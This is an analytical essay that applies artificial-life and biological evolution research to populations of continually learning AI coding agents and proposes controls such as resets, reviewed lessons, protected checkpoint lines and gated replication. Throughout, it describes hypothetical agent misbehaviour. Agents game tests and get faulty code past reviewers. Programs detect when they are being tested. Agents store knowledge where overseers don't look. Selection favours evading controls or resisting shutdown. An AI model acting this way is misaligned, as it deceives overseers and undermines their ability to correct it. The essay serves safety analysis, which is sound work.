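A coding agent would resemble these parasites if it stopped writing tests and relied on its teammates' tests instead. It would finish more tasks and score higher, but only while most other agents still wrote tests.

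### How a complex ability evolved in Avida

Programs in Tierra had no task except copying themselves, but programs in Avida can earn extra processor time by performing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves. The ability was EQU, a logic function that compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. Avida's programming language has only one basic logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times in the right combination to perform EQU.

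Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but not calculate anything. In the main experiment, the researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. Performing either of the two easiest functions doubled a program's speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. Other populations received no reward for some or all of the simpler functions.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
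|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more variants than those in the first (an average of 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). Selection did not preserve the simpler functions that EQU builds on. No single simpler function was essential, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

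Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage in full. EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The change just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change, EQU disappeared. An operator who copied only the top tenth of agents would probably have removed such a lineage just before EQU appeared. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive avoids this by keeping low-scoring agents.

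Unwanted abilities could develop in steps too. An agent might learn to find out which tests cover its changes and to rerun tests that sometimes fail for no good reason. The company would reward both habits, since the first saves time and the second is sensible. If the agent then starts making small random edits between reruns, it has a way to get faulty code past the tests.

### Two ways to define open-endedness

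Avida offered no reward for any function harder than EQU, so the experiment could not show whether evolution would have continued. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex forms, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they have no agreed definition. Taylor's *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* informally defines an open-ended system as one that stays so interesting that the researcher doesn't want to switch it off.

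Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, propose a measurable test. They give each component of a system, such as a type of program, a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. Its value is the component's activity, a_i. The total and mean activity at time t are

A(t) = Σ a_i(t) and Ā(t) = A(t)/D(t),

where D(t) is the number of different components present. The researchers also measure new activity, which comes from components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful. To rule out luck, they compare a simulation with a "shadow" in which births and deaths happen at the same times but strike individuals at random, much like the control in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

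The results fall into three classes:

- There is no adaptive activity.
- Useful components keep appearing, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits.
- Useful components keep appearing and diversity grows without limit, so total activity does too.

The fossil record belongs to the unbounded class. Echo, a simulated world whose agents fight, trade and mate, does not.

The company could apply this test to the lessons in its agents' notes. If the notes contain 200 different lessons that have been in use for 30 weeks on average, total activity is 6,000. If every new lesson displaces an old one, activity stays bounded no matter how much work the agents do. The number of lineages can't grow indefinitely either, because there are only 1,000 places.

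Passing the test may not mean much. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* presents toy models that showed unbounded activity but were so unimpressive that he concluded the measure must leave something out. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* describes a stricter version of the test and reports that only one self-contained artificial system, his own Geb, has passed it. Even in Geb, it soon becomes hard to see what the evolved agents are doing.

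Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the output at time T after seeing everything up to time t. A system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With fixed knowledge, the observer eventually meets something harder to predict.
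- **Learnability:** if t < t′ < T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always improves the prediction.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

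This definition is useful to an operator that has to audit its agents. If the company's agents were open-ended from its auditors' point of view, tests written in March would miss more and more of what the agents did in later months. Auditors who kept studying the agents would predict them better than auditors who stopped, but they would always have more to learn.

### Why artificial worlds run out of novelty

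*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety of programs at first but eventually produced little that was new. Large changes can still follow a long plateau, however. In several of Ray's long runs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them. A long quiet period in a deployment therefore would not prove that selection had finished producing changes.

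The simplest explanation for plateaus is that the programs run out of things to achieve. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It showed little that was new after about a month of training, because the range of tasks and the size of its neural network were limited.

Living things avoid this limit partly because they create opportunities for each other. Tierra's parasites had a similar effect. When Ray ran 20 host types together without parasites, only eight survived, but 15 survived a slightly longer run with one parasite added. Letting programs change their environment may not be enough to avoid the limit. In *Genesis* (2026), evolution stayed active in seven of 12 runs after the researchers removed all external rewards, but a measure called EPC levelled off between 140 and 155 in all seven. Letting agents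 leave lasting chemicals in their surroundings did not produce open-ended growth without selection that depended on how common each type was.

Small populations can also lose useful behaviour by accident. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulated agents that had no set goal but had to find food and water. In large worlds, agents with good sensors reliably evolved long trips between the two. In small worlds, this behaviour sometimes appeared, but chance events or harmful mutations could wipe it out.

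A slight difference in conditions may determine whether a population stalls. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) found a threshold beyond which complexity could grow until it reached the simulation's limit. Growth was most likely when random influences were strong but somewhat weaker than deterministic ones.

### Programs that evolved copying and calculation together

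People wrote the first programs in Tierra and Avida to copy themselves. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world that started with random bytes instead. It contained 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, divided equally among 32 niches. When two programs met, the system joined them, ran the combined code and split the result into two new programs. One program copied itself over the other only if its code happened to do so.

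The task in each niche was to calculate a different polynomial. Before a program could meet another, it had to take a test with three random inputs. Programs that passed had a 100% chance of meeting a partner, reduced if they calculated slowly, while those that failed had a 30% chance.

Over a million rounds, both copying and calculation evolved. The first successful copying method used all 32 bytes, and as it spread, the number of solved tasks fell. A method that needed only a few bytes then replaced it, which left room for calculation. The compact method also survived mutations better and took over even without tasks, though more slowly.

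In a minority of runs, programs evolved the ability to distinguish the test from a real meeting. The test stored its input in a part of the processor that was always zero during meetings, so a nonzero value there indicated a test. Programs used this cue to stop early and avoid the deduction for slow calculation. The Avida programs in Ofria's experiment had used a similar cue to hide how fast they could copy themselves.

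Harder tasks depended on exchange between niches. When niches were completely separate, programs solved only the simplest polynomials. When 5% of meetings could involve a partner from anywhere, solutions to easy tasks spread and became starting points for harder ones. A rate of 50% worked less well. Giving a single task the whole population, 32 times as many programs as one niche, didn't help much, and neither did partial credit for nearly correct answers.

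A company whose teams do different work and occasionally exchange agents has a similar structure. More complex abilities might evolve there, wanted or not, than in a company that judges all its agents on one task.

### Whether language models remove the plateaus

Random mutation rarely finds a useful change, but language models can propose sensible ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that models trained on human data can produce variations and judge which ones people would find interesting. A language model can also skip many of the small steps that evolution needs, for example by writing a program for EQU directly.

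Searches that use language models still get stuck. In *From Search to Signal* (2026), 12 of 14 runs on one problem went through at least 100 consecutive groups of generated programs without improving the best score. *ExpEvolve* (2026) changes how it chooses new edits when its best score has not risen for a few generations, and it reverses these changes as soon as the score improves.

These searches work on fixed problems, however, so their scores must level off as programs approach the best possible solution. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes the fixed target by having a model look at a simulation and propose what the simulation should evolve toward next. This raised a measure of visual novelty by only 0.009, on a scale where zero means an image repeats an earlier one. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives a population of language-model agents no objective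 at all. It also points out that novelty is hard to measure in any such experiment, because researchers usually have to decide in advance what to count, but an open-ended system can produce kinds of novelty nobody anticipated.

Intelligent variation probably gets evolution past plateaus where the next improvement is hard to find. The agents that produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went far beyond anything random mutation has achieved, although nobody was selecting among them. It doesn't help when no further improvement is possible or when there is no room to store one.

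A deployment may not have that limit, because people keep bringing it new work. Channon distinguishes self-contained systems from systems with continuing human activity, such as the global economy. Systems of the second kind can draw on open-endedness that already exists. The plateaus in Tierra and Avida are therefore weak evidence that the company's agents would stop changing. If the agents kept changing, much of the novelty might come from customers' requests and the agents' own reasoning rather than from selection.

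### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that the continuing creativity an operator might want from its agents is in tension with control. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the system rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually translates the designer's goal directly, but in an open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions will lead to good results, so the designer is more like someone regulating an economy.

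Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, but people pursue food, sex and many other things, and use birth control. They add that this gap between what was selected for and what people want has been good for people, because a society that cared only about reproduction would have no use for much of what makes life worthwhile. Most AI safety research tries to close such gaps. In the company, the gap could help or harm, since an agent copied for its acceptance rate might come to care about good code or about pleasing reviewers.

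Evidence from biology is mixed. By controlling which foxes reproduced, breeders made them tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what evolution has produced. But the cane toads that people released in Australia, which nobody controlled once they were free, devastated wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but they suggest an experiment that an operator could run. The operator would stop an evolving population, start several separate runs from that point and see how far they diverge. The Avida results suggest that the runs could diverge widely, since 27 of the 50 populations with the same starting point and rewards never evolved EQU.

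*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that people have to keep updating constraints, because those that work at first can become ineffective as a system changes. It adds that values can also shift, since they arise from interactions between agents, models and tools instead of a fixed objective. Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic about guiding open-ended systems toward knowledge that people can understand and benefit from. Both positions depend on people keeping up with what the system produces, which would be difficult for a company whose agents store what they learn in weights.

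### What carries over to a deployment

Evolving programs probably tend to exploit each other, but this depends on what they can access. Tierra's parasites needed access to their neighbours' code, and in the experiments John describes, the agents' sensors affected whether they evolved to fight. For the company, the risk is greatest where agents share notes, tools or tests. Evolving agents would also be likely to exploit the rules of their environment, since this happened in systems with very different rules and tasks.

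Dependence on stepping stones applies less fully to language models, which can skip steps that appear in their training data or that they can work out by reasoning. For abilities they can't reach this way, agents would still need earlier versions that were useful enough to survive.

Artificial life systems do not generally show steady growth in complexity. In Tierra, growth depended on how Ray distributed processor time. Equal turns favoured short programs, which is one reason parasites did well. When he favoured long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions and then stopped growing, though in one run they exceeded 23,000. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* raises the possibility that even nature's trend toward complexity may exist partly because life started out simple and had little room to become simpler.

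The programs in Tierra and Avida were too simple to have goals, so these experiments also give no reason to expect or rule out any particular goal, such as a desire for power.

Unlike these programs, the company's agents don't have to evolve a way to copy themselves, and their copies can be exact. When Cicala and colleagues gave their programs guaranteed, exact copying, the population solved more of the hard tasks. Exact copying also removes a danger that complex programs faced in Tierra, where two populations died out after their programs grew so long that copying errors probably ruined most offspring.

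The number of rounds differs even more. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, EQU took about 4,400 times as long to appear as the ancestor took to reproduce. At one round of copying a week, that would be about 84 years, while the ten or so rounds that parasites needed in Tierra would take less than three months. Learning could shorten both, since an agent can notice that its teammates' tests already cover its code without waiting for a mutation.

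## How resets and control of copying limit evolution

A habit that needs ten rounds of copying to spread can't spread if the operator resets the population after five. Most animals and plants have a similar limit. A human body contains trillions of cells, which differ slightly because of mutations, but each child begins as one cell.

### Why bodies start again from one cell

A bottleneck of this kind protects a body against cells that multiply without doing their share of the work. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a simple organism are cheats of this sort. If the organism reproduces by shedding clumps of 50 random cells, 99.5% of its offspring contain at least one cheat, and the cheats can keep multiplying there. If it reproduces through single cells, 90% of its offspring contain no cheats. The other 10% consist entirely of cheats, so they have no working cells to exploit and will probably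 do badly. The bottleneck therefore puts cheats and working cells in separate bodies, and selection among those bodies works against the cheats.

Many animals also set their reproductive cells, the germ line, apart early in development. A lineage of skin cells may grow at its neighbours' expense, but it contributes no cells to the next generation, so it dies with the body. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses transmissible cancers, a rare exception. These tumours, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves, can pass from one animal to another. They have outlived the animals in which they arose and now evolve as separate lineages.

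Single-cell stages may have evolved for a simpler reason than protection against cheats. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* (2017) suggests that a group shedding one cell at a time stays as large as possible and so keeps the advantages of its size. The bottleneck would still remove differences among cells, but as a side effect.

### Bacteria with two kinds of life cycle

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tested how the choice of founding cell affects what evolves. They used a bacterium that consumes the oxygen in a vial of still broth. Mutants that produce a glue can form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making the glue slows a cell's growth, so cheats that stop making it spread through the mat until it collapses.

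In one life cycle, the cheats served as seeds. Each mat grew for six days from a single glue-producing type. The researchers then moved only the cheats to a fresh vial, where they had three days to give rise to new glue producers by mutation. One colony of the new glue producers founded the next mat. A line died out if its mat collapsed too soon or if it failed to produce the next type in time.

In a first trial, all 120 lines went extinct by the sixth generation. For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight and replaced each line that failed with a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. After ten generations, the evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors, but each mat contained fewer cells. In the control experiment, a glue producer founded each new mat directly, and the researchers left the cheats behind. These lines did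 not evolve a controlled alternation between the two types, and their success did not harm their cells.

The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in a DNA repair gene made copying errors more common, especially in a run of seven identical DNA letters within a gene that controls the glue. Gaining or losing a letter turned the gene off, and a later error could turn it back on. By the eleventh generation, this line differed from its ancestor by 53 mutations. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) continued the line for ten more generations in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, and versions with the switch died out less often than versions without it. A new switch evolved in one group that lacked one.

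Hammerschmidt and colleagues described the fitness of the lines as "decoupled" from the fitness of the cells. Some of them later questioned this description in Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, arguing that the two must agree if both are measured over the same period. They did not dispute that the lines improved.

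Evolution continued even though both life cycles passed through a single cell. The bottleneck removed differences within each mat, but every founding cell carried its line's mutations forward, including a mutation that made further mutations more likely. A company that rebuilt all its teams each month from one agent in the best team would carry changes forward in the same way. To prevent changes from accumulating, the researchers would have had to start every generation from the same frozen ancestor. An operator can do this easily with software by restoring the original checkpoint exactly.

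### When the whole group becomes the unit

Rainey argues that a new evolutionary individual arises when a group starts to reproduce and pass on traits as a whole. The cheats in the bacterial mats became part of such an individual because the mats reproduced through them, whereas transmissible cancers broke away from the animals they arose in. The parts of a new individual usually lose their independence. For example, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, lost most of its genome.

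Rainey's main concern, which is speculative, is that people and AI could together form such an individual. He gives companies as one example. They compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting and recruit new staff around it. The new company would resemble its parent, and the market could then select among lineages of companies. People would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines.

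### Five ways to limit what instances inherit

The company with 1,000 coding agents could restrict inheritance in several ways, and could combine them.

| Policy | Inherited differences that survive | What selection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset after every task | None | Choose between checkpoints |
| Periodic reset to a tested checkpoint | Those that arise between resets | Spread habits until the next reset |
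| Reset that keeps reviewed lessons | The approved lessons | Favour lessons that get through the review |
| Limit on distance from the checkpoint | Everything within the limit | Push agents towards the limit and change what the measure misses |
| Copying only from a protected line | None, unless developers train on the agents' work | Shift work between agents and choose between checkpoints |

Full resets give the most protection but discard the most learning. They would bring back a problem the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes, in which a coding assistant frustrates its user by making the same mistake after a hundred corrections.

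Periodic resets are a compromise, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on the interval between them. In this example, agents each week close a tenth of the remaining gap between their skill and the best they could reach. At the start of each period, one agent in 1,000 has a harmful habit that gives it 1.5 times as many successors as other agents, and the company copies agents weekly.

| Weeks between resets | Average share of possible learning in use | Agents with the harmful habit just before a reset |
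|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 13 | 43% | 16% |
| 26 | 64% | 97% |

Resetting agents every 26 weeks instead of every 13 increases learning by half but lets the habit take over, because learning slows as agents approach their best while a rare habit spreads exponentially. The right interval depends on the size of the habit's advantage, which the company probably doesn't know. If agents with the habit had only 1.1 times as many successors as those without it, 1.2% of agents would have the habit after 26 weeks.

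A reset also can't stop agents from relearning a habit. If satisfied users taught the last generation of agents to refuse fewer dangerous requests, they will teach the next one to do the same. The company has to change what the agents learn from, or reset them before the habit becomes strong.

### Restoring copies from a trusted state

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses resets for software copies of human minds like those in Hanson's essay. As the copies diverge, some might stop serving the purpose they were made for. A group could avoid this by regularly shutting down its working copies and restoring new ones from a saved state it trusts. Testing that state thoroughly is worthwhile because the group can reuse it many times.

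Resets work best with minds that care more about their group than about their own continuation, since most people would resist being shut down. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of such minds, which he calls superorganisms. Their close coordination might help solve global problems, but it could also make them better at overriding human values.

The same concern applies to the company. Restoring all 1,000 agents from one checkpoint removes most conflicts between them, but it also gives them the same faults. If the checkpoint tends to overlook a certain security hole, an agent reviewing a teammate's code will probably miss it too, whereas an agent that had learned separately might catch it. The company could reduce this risk by alternating between two tested checkpoints with different training, or by using one to write code and the other to review it.

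### Passing on only reviewed lessons

If agents keep their lessons as text, the company can reset everything else and give the new agents only the lessons that reviewers approve. This preserves much of the useful learning, but it also selects for lessons that get through review.

If each of the 1,000 agents submits five lessons a month and 2% of the lessons are harmful, reviewers face 100 harmful lessons among 5,000. If they catch 90% of these, the other ten go to all 1,000 agents. Before the review, each harmful lesson might have affected only one agent. Sharing lessons widely after an imperfect review can therefore spread a bad lesson further than not sharing them.

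Repeated submissions make this worse. If a harmful shortcut has a 10% chance of approval each time, and 20 agents discover it independently and submit it to reviewers who judge each submission afresh, the chance that at least one version gets through is 88%. The surviving lessons will tend to be those that many agents keep rediscovering and that sound reasonable to a busy reviewer. If agents can see the decisions, they might also learn which wording reviewers accept.

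The company can weaken this selection by keeping a record of rejected lessons and by making approved ones expire unless someone shows they still help. It should also test lessons in combination, since two useful habits can be harmful together. The best test is to load all the approved lessons into a fresh instance and see what it does.

One partial solution for lessons stored in weights is to keep the agent that learned them on the job, but as an adviser. It writes short instructions in plain language, and an instance of the tested checkpoint does the work. Reviewers can read everything the adviser passes to that instance, although an instruction may still have effects they don't foresee.

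### Limiting the distance from the checkpoint

Instead of resetting agents on a schedule, the company could let them learn until they have moved a certain distance from the checkpoint. The Oxford group suggests such drift bounds, with automatic re-evaluation when a model exceeds them. Someone has to decide how to measure the distance. One common measure of the difference in behaviour is

D = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a q(a|s) log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)),

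where P(s) is how often situation s occurs, and p(a|s) and q(a|s) are the probabilities that the checkpoint and the agent take action a in that situation. With two actions and one situation, this has the same form as Lo and Zhao's growth regret.

Because D is an average over situations, important changes in rare situations can have little effect on it. The original checkpoint might ask a person in 99% of the cases where it finds a password, while an agent that has learned on the job asks in only 1%. If passwords turn up in one task in 10,000, this reversal adds about 0.00045 to D. Beginning 55% of explanations with a summary, instead of the checkpoint's 50%, adds about 0.005, eleven times as much. A limit on D would therefore restrict the harmless change more than the dangerous one. The company could set separate limits for critical situations, but only for those it thinks of in advance.

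Distances between weights have a similar weakness, since small changes in weights can have large effects on behaviour. The Oxford group would prefer to check after each update whether the mechanisms that make a model refuse harmful requests are still intact, which might reveal damage before behaviour changes. But in January 2026 the group wrote that researchers had no mature methods for tracking these mechanisms while a model learns.

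The reference point for measuring change also matters. If each approved version becomes the new starting point, a year of small permitted changes can take the agents much further from the original checkpoint than any single change could. Measuring from a fixed checkpoint prevents this, but eventually stops useful learning too.

### Copying only from a protected line

A germ line for AI would be a series of checkpoints that never do customers' work. Developers improve and test these checkpoints, and the company starts all its working agents from them. The agents can learn freely, but the company never copies them to make new checkpoints or agents. If one of them finds a way to please reviewers without doing its job, the habit disappears when the company stops that agent.

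The separation fails if developers train the next checkpoint on the working agents' transcripts. If they choose transcripts by the operator's score, the behaviour of high-scoring agents enters the protected line, including any gaming of the score. Similarly, about 8% of the human genome consists of remnants of viruses that infected reproductive cells and then passed from parents to children.

Developers can hardly avoid using some deployment data, since it shows them what customers need. They could use it to find the tasks agents fail at, then write new training material for those tasks instead of copying the agents' answers. This is slower and costs more, but it passes on information about the work without passing on the agents' habits.

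### Gating replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controlling copying across the whole AI industry, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, people would have to approve actions by which an AI deploys or hosts itself. Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and have them reviewed. Routine tests would make deception a disadvantage, and governments would add licences, staged releases and audits.

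Approving every new instance by hand would be impractical. If each of the company's 1,000 agents started ten helpers a day and a person spent one minute on each request, approval would take 167 hours a day. Most of these helpers don't need individual approval, because a fresh copy of a tested checkpoint inherits nothing that an agent has learned. Review matters mainly for copies that include learned weights, notes or a conversation. Software could automatically grant requests to start an instance from an approved state and send all others to a person.

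Rana and Singh suggest rules that would support this arrangement. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Agents would not be able to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and would have to pass shutdown tests agreed in advance. If the company discovered a fault in one agent, it could use its records to find the copies that had inherited the fault and stop them without resetting the whole population.

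Rana and Singh would apply such controls after checking a system for five properties: creation of new instances, lasting inheritance, ways of producing variation, selection pressure, and access to the outside environment. The 1,000-agent company has at least lasting inheritance, ways of producing variation, and selection pressure. Whether it has the first property depends on whether agents can start copies without a person, and whether it has the last depends on what their tools can reach.

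### When imperfect control selects for evasion

Müller and colleagues doubt that partial control over AI reproduction will last. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they want human control to be "absolute and complete", because any weaker control selects most strongly for traits that help AI escape it. They compare this to the wide use of antibiotics, which promotes resistant bacteria. Boudry quotes the comparison and accepts it for AI that reproduces outside human control.

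A strict check can strongly favor agents that evade it. If a check removes 99% of ordinary harmful agents but only half of those that can evade it, the evaders are 50 times as likely to survive each round. If a lax check removes half of the ordinary harmful agents and a quarter of the evaders, the evaders are only 1.5 times as likely to survive. The strict check still leaves far fewer harmful agents at first, but if the survivors multiply, evasion becomes common sooner than under the lax check.

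Controls on an operator's population can select for evasion only if something gets past them and then reproduces. A complete reset leaves no survivors, so it can't select for evasion, but an incomplete one can. For example, a company might erase its agents' memory files but forget that some agents also write advice to themselves in code comments. After the reset, the only lessons left are those in the comments. New agents read them while they work and may start leaving such comments themselves. If this happens at every reset, more and more of what the agents know will end up where the company doesn't look, even if no agent intends to hide anything.

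Perfect control may not be necessary if the company uses several independent checks. Doctors treat tuberculosis with a combination of drugs because few bacteria resist all of them. If one agent in 100 could get past each of three unrelated checks, only about one in a million could get past all three, and a population of 1,000 would be unlikely to contain one. This estimate holds only if the checks are unrelated, and three language models with similar training might all accept the same misleading explanation.

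### A vaccine redesigned to evolve more slowly

The oral polio vaccine, which contains live but weakened viruses, shows how imperfect control can limit evolution. Manufacturers grow each batch from a tested seed stock and limit the number of generations between the stock and the batch, much like an operator with a protected line. But the virus continues to evolve after vaccination because it multiplies in children's intestines and spreads to other people.

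A few mutations accounted for much of the weakness of Sabin 2, the older vaccine strain against type 2 polio. A one-letter change in its genetic code could reverse one of the most important mutations, and viruses with this change multiplied better in the intestine. Where many children lacked immunity, the virus could spread for months, gather further changes and exchange genetic material with related viruses. Some of its descendants regained the ability to paralyse people and caused outbreaks.

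*Engineering the Live-Attenuated Polio Vaccine to Prevent Reversion to Virulence* (Yeh and colleagues, 2020) describes a redesigned strain, nOPV2, with three kinds of changes:

- The designers rewrote the region with the critical mutation so that no single-letter change would restore the virus's strength.
- They moved an element that the virus needs for copying next to this region. A virus that swaps the region for a relative's version then loses the element too.
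- They altered the virus's copying enzyme to make fewer errors and fewer exchanges with other viruses.

Peak, Lyons and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect in *Monitoring the Risk of Type-2 Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Emergence During Roll-Out of Type-2 Novel Oral Polio Vaccine*. By August 2024, health workers had given about 1.19 billion doses of nOPV2, nearly all in Africa. Researchers had detected 18 separate emergences of circulating virus derived from nOPV2 there, compared with about 76 expected from the older vaccine. The expected number comes from a model that accounts for known risk factors, so it is less certain than the count. Still, the reduction of about 76% is substantial, and it didn't require perfect control.

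The designers of nOPV2 could draw on decades of research showing which mutations kept the virus weak and how it lost them. Nobody can yet identify the few weights that keep an AI agent honest and redesign them so that no small update reverses their effect. AI companies could more easily imitate the designers' efforts to slow down change, for example by allowing an agent to learn about a customer's software but not about when to ask for permission. The Oxford group has proposed a version of this idea, which separates stable components that encode safe behaviour from components that learn, but the proposal has not been fully developed.

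### Commercial pressure against resets

The Oxford group calls the pressure towards continual learning immense, because users want models that adapt to them and businesses want models that improve from feedback. In the earlier example, a company that resets its agents every 13 weeks uses less than half of the learning available to it. A competitor that never resets will soon have more skilled agents, and any harmful habits they acquire may take much longer to show.

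Resets also become harder to justify the longer a company waits. In the same example, an agent has closed 34% of its skill gap after four weeks and 94% after 26. A manager who postpones a reset at four weeks will have a stronger reason to postpone it at 26, when the habit has spread to nearly all the agents. If the company sets a schedule in advance, the manager doesn't have to make this decision each time.

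Some measures have few drawbacks. Lineage records and update logs don't erase anything an agent has learned, and they help engineers trace ordinary bugs. Testing saved copies and then discarding them keeps working agents from learning about the tests, which the Oxford group considers a risk of continuous evaluation. Passing on reviewed lessons recovers part of what a reset would lose. A rule that binds all competitors would remove the disadvantage of adopting more burdensome measures alone, as the helmet rule did in hockey. The licences that Müller and colleagues propose could include such a rule.

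A company that regularly resets its agents will still be tempted to exempt the most valuable ones. If managers exempt 5% of the agents each time, those agents keep everything they have learned while the other 95% start again, so only the exempt lineages can accumulate changes over several years. The resets would then select for whatever persuades managers to grant an exemption, whether that is exceptional skill or the hard-to-maintain code in the earlier example.
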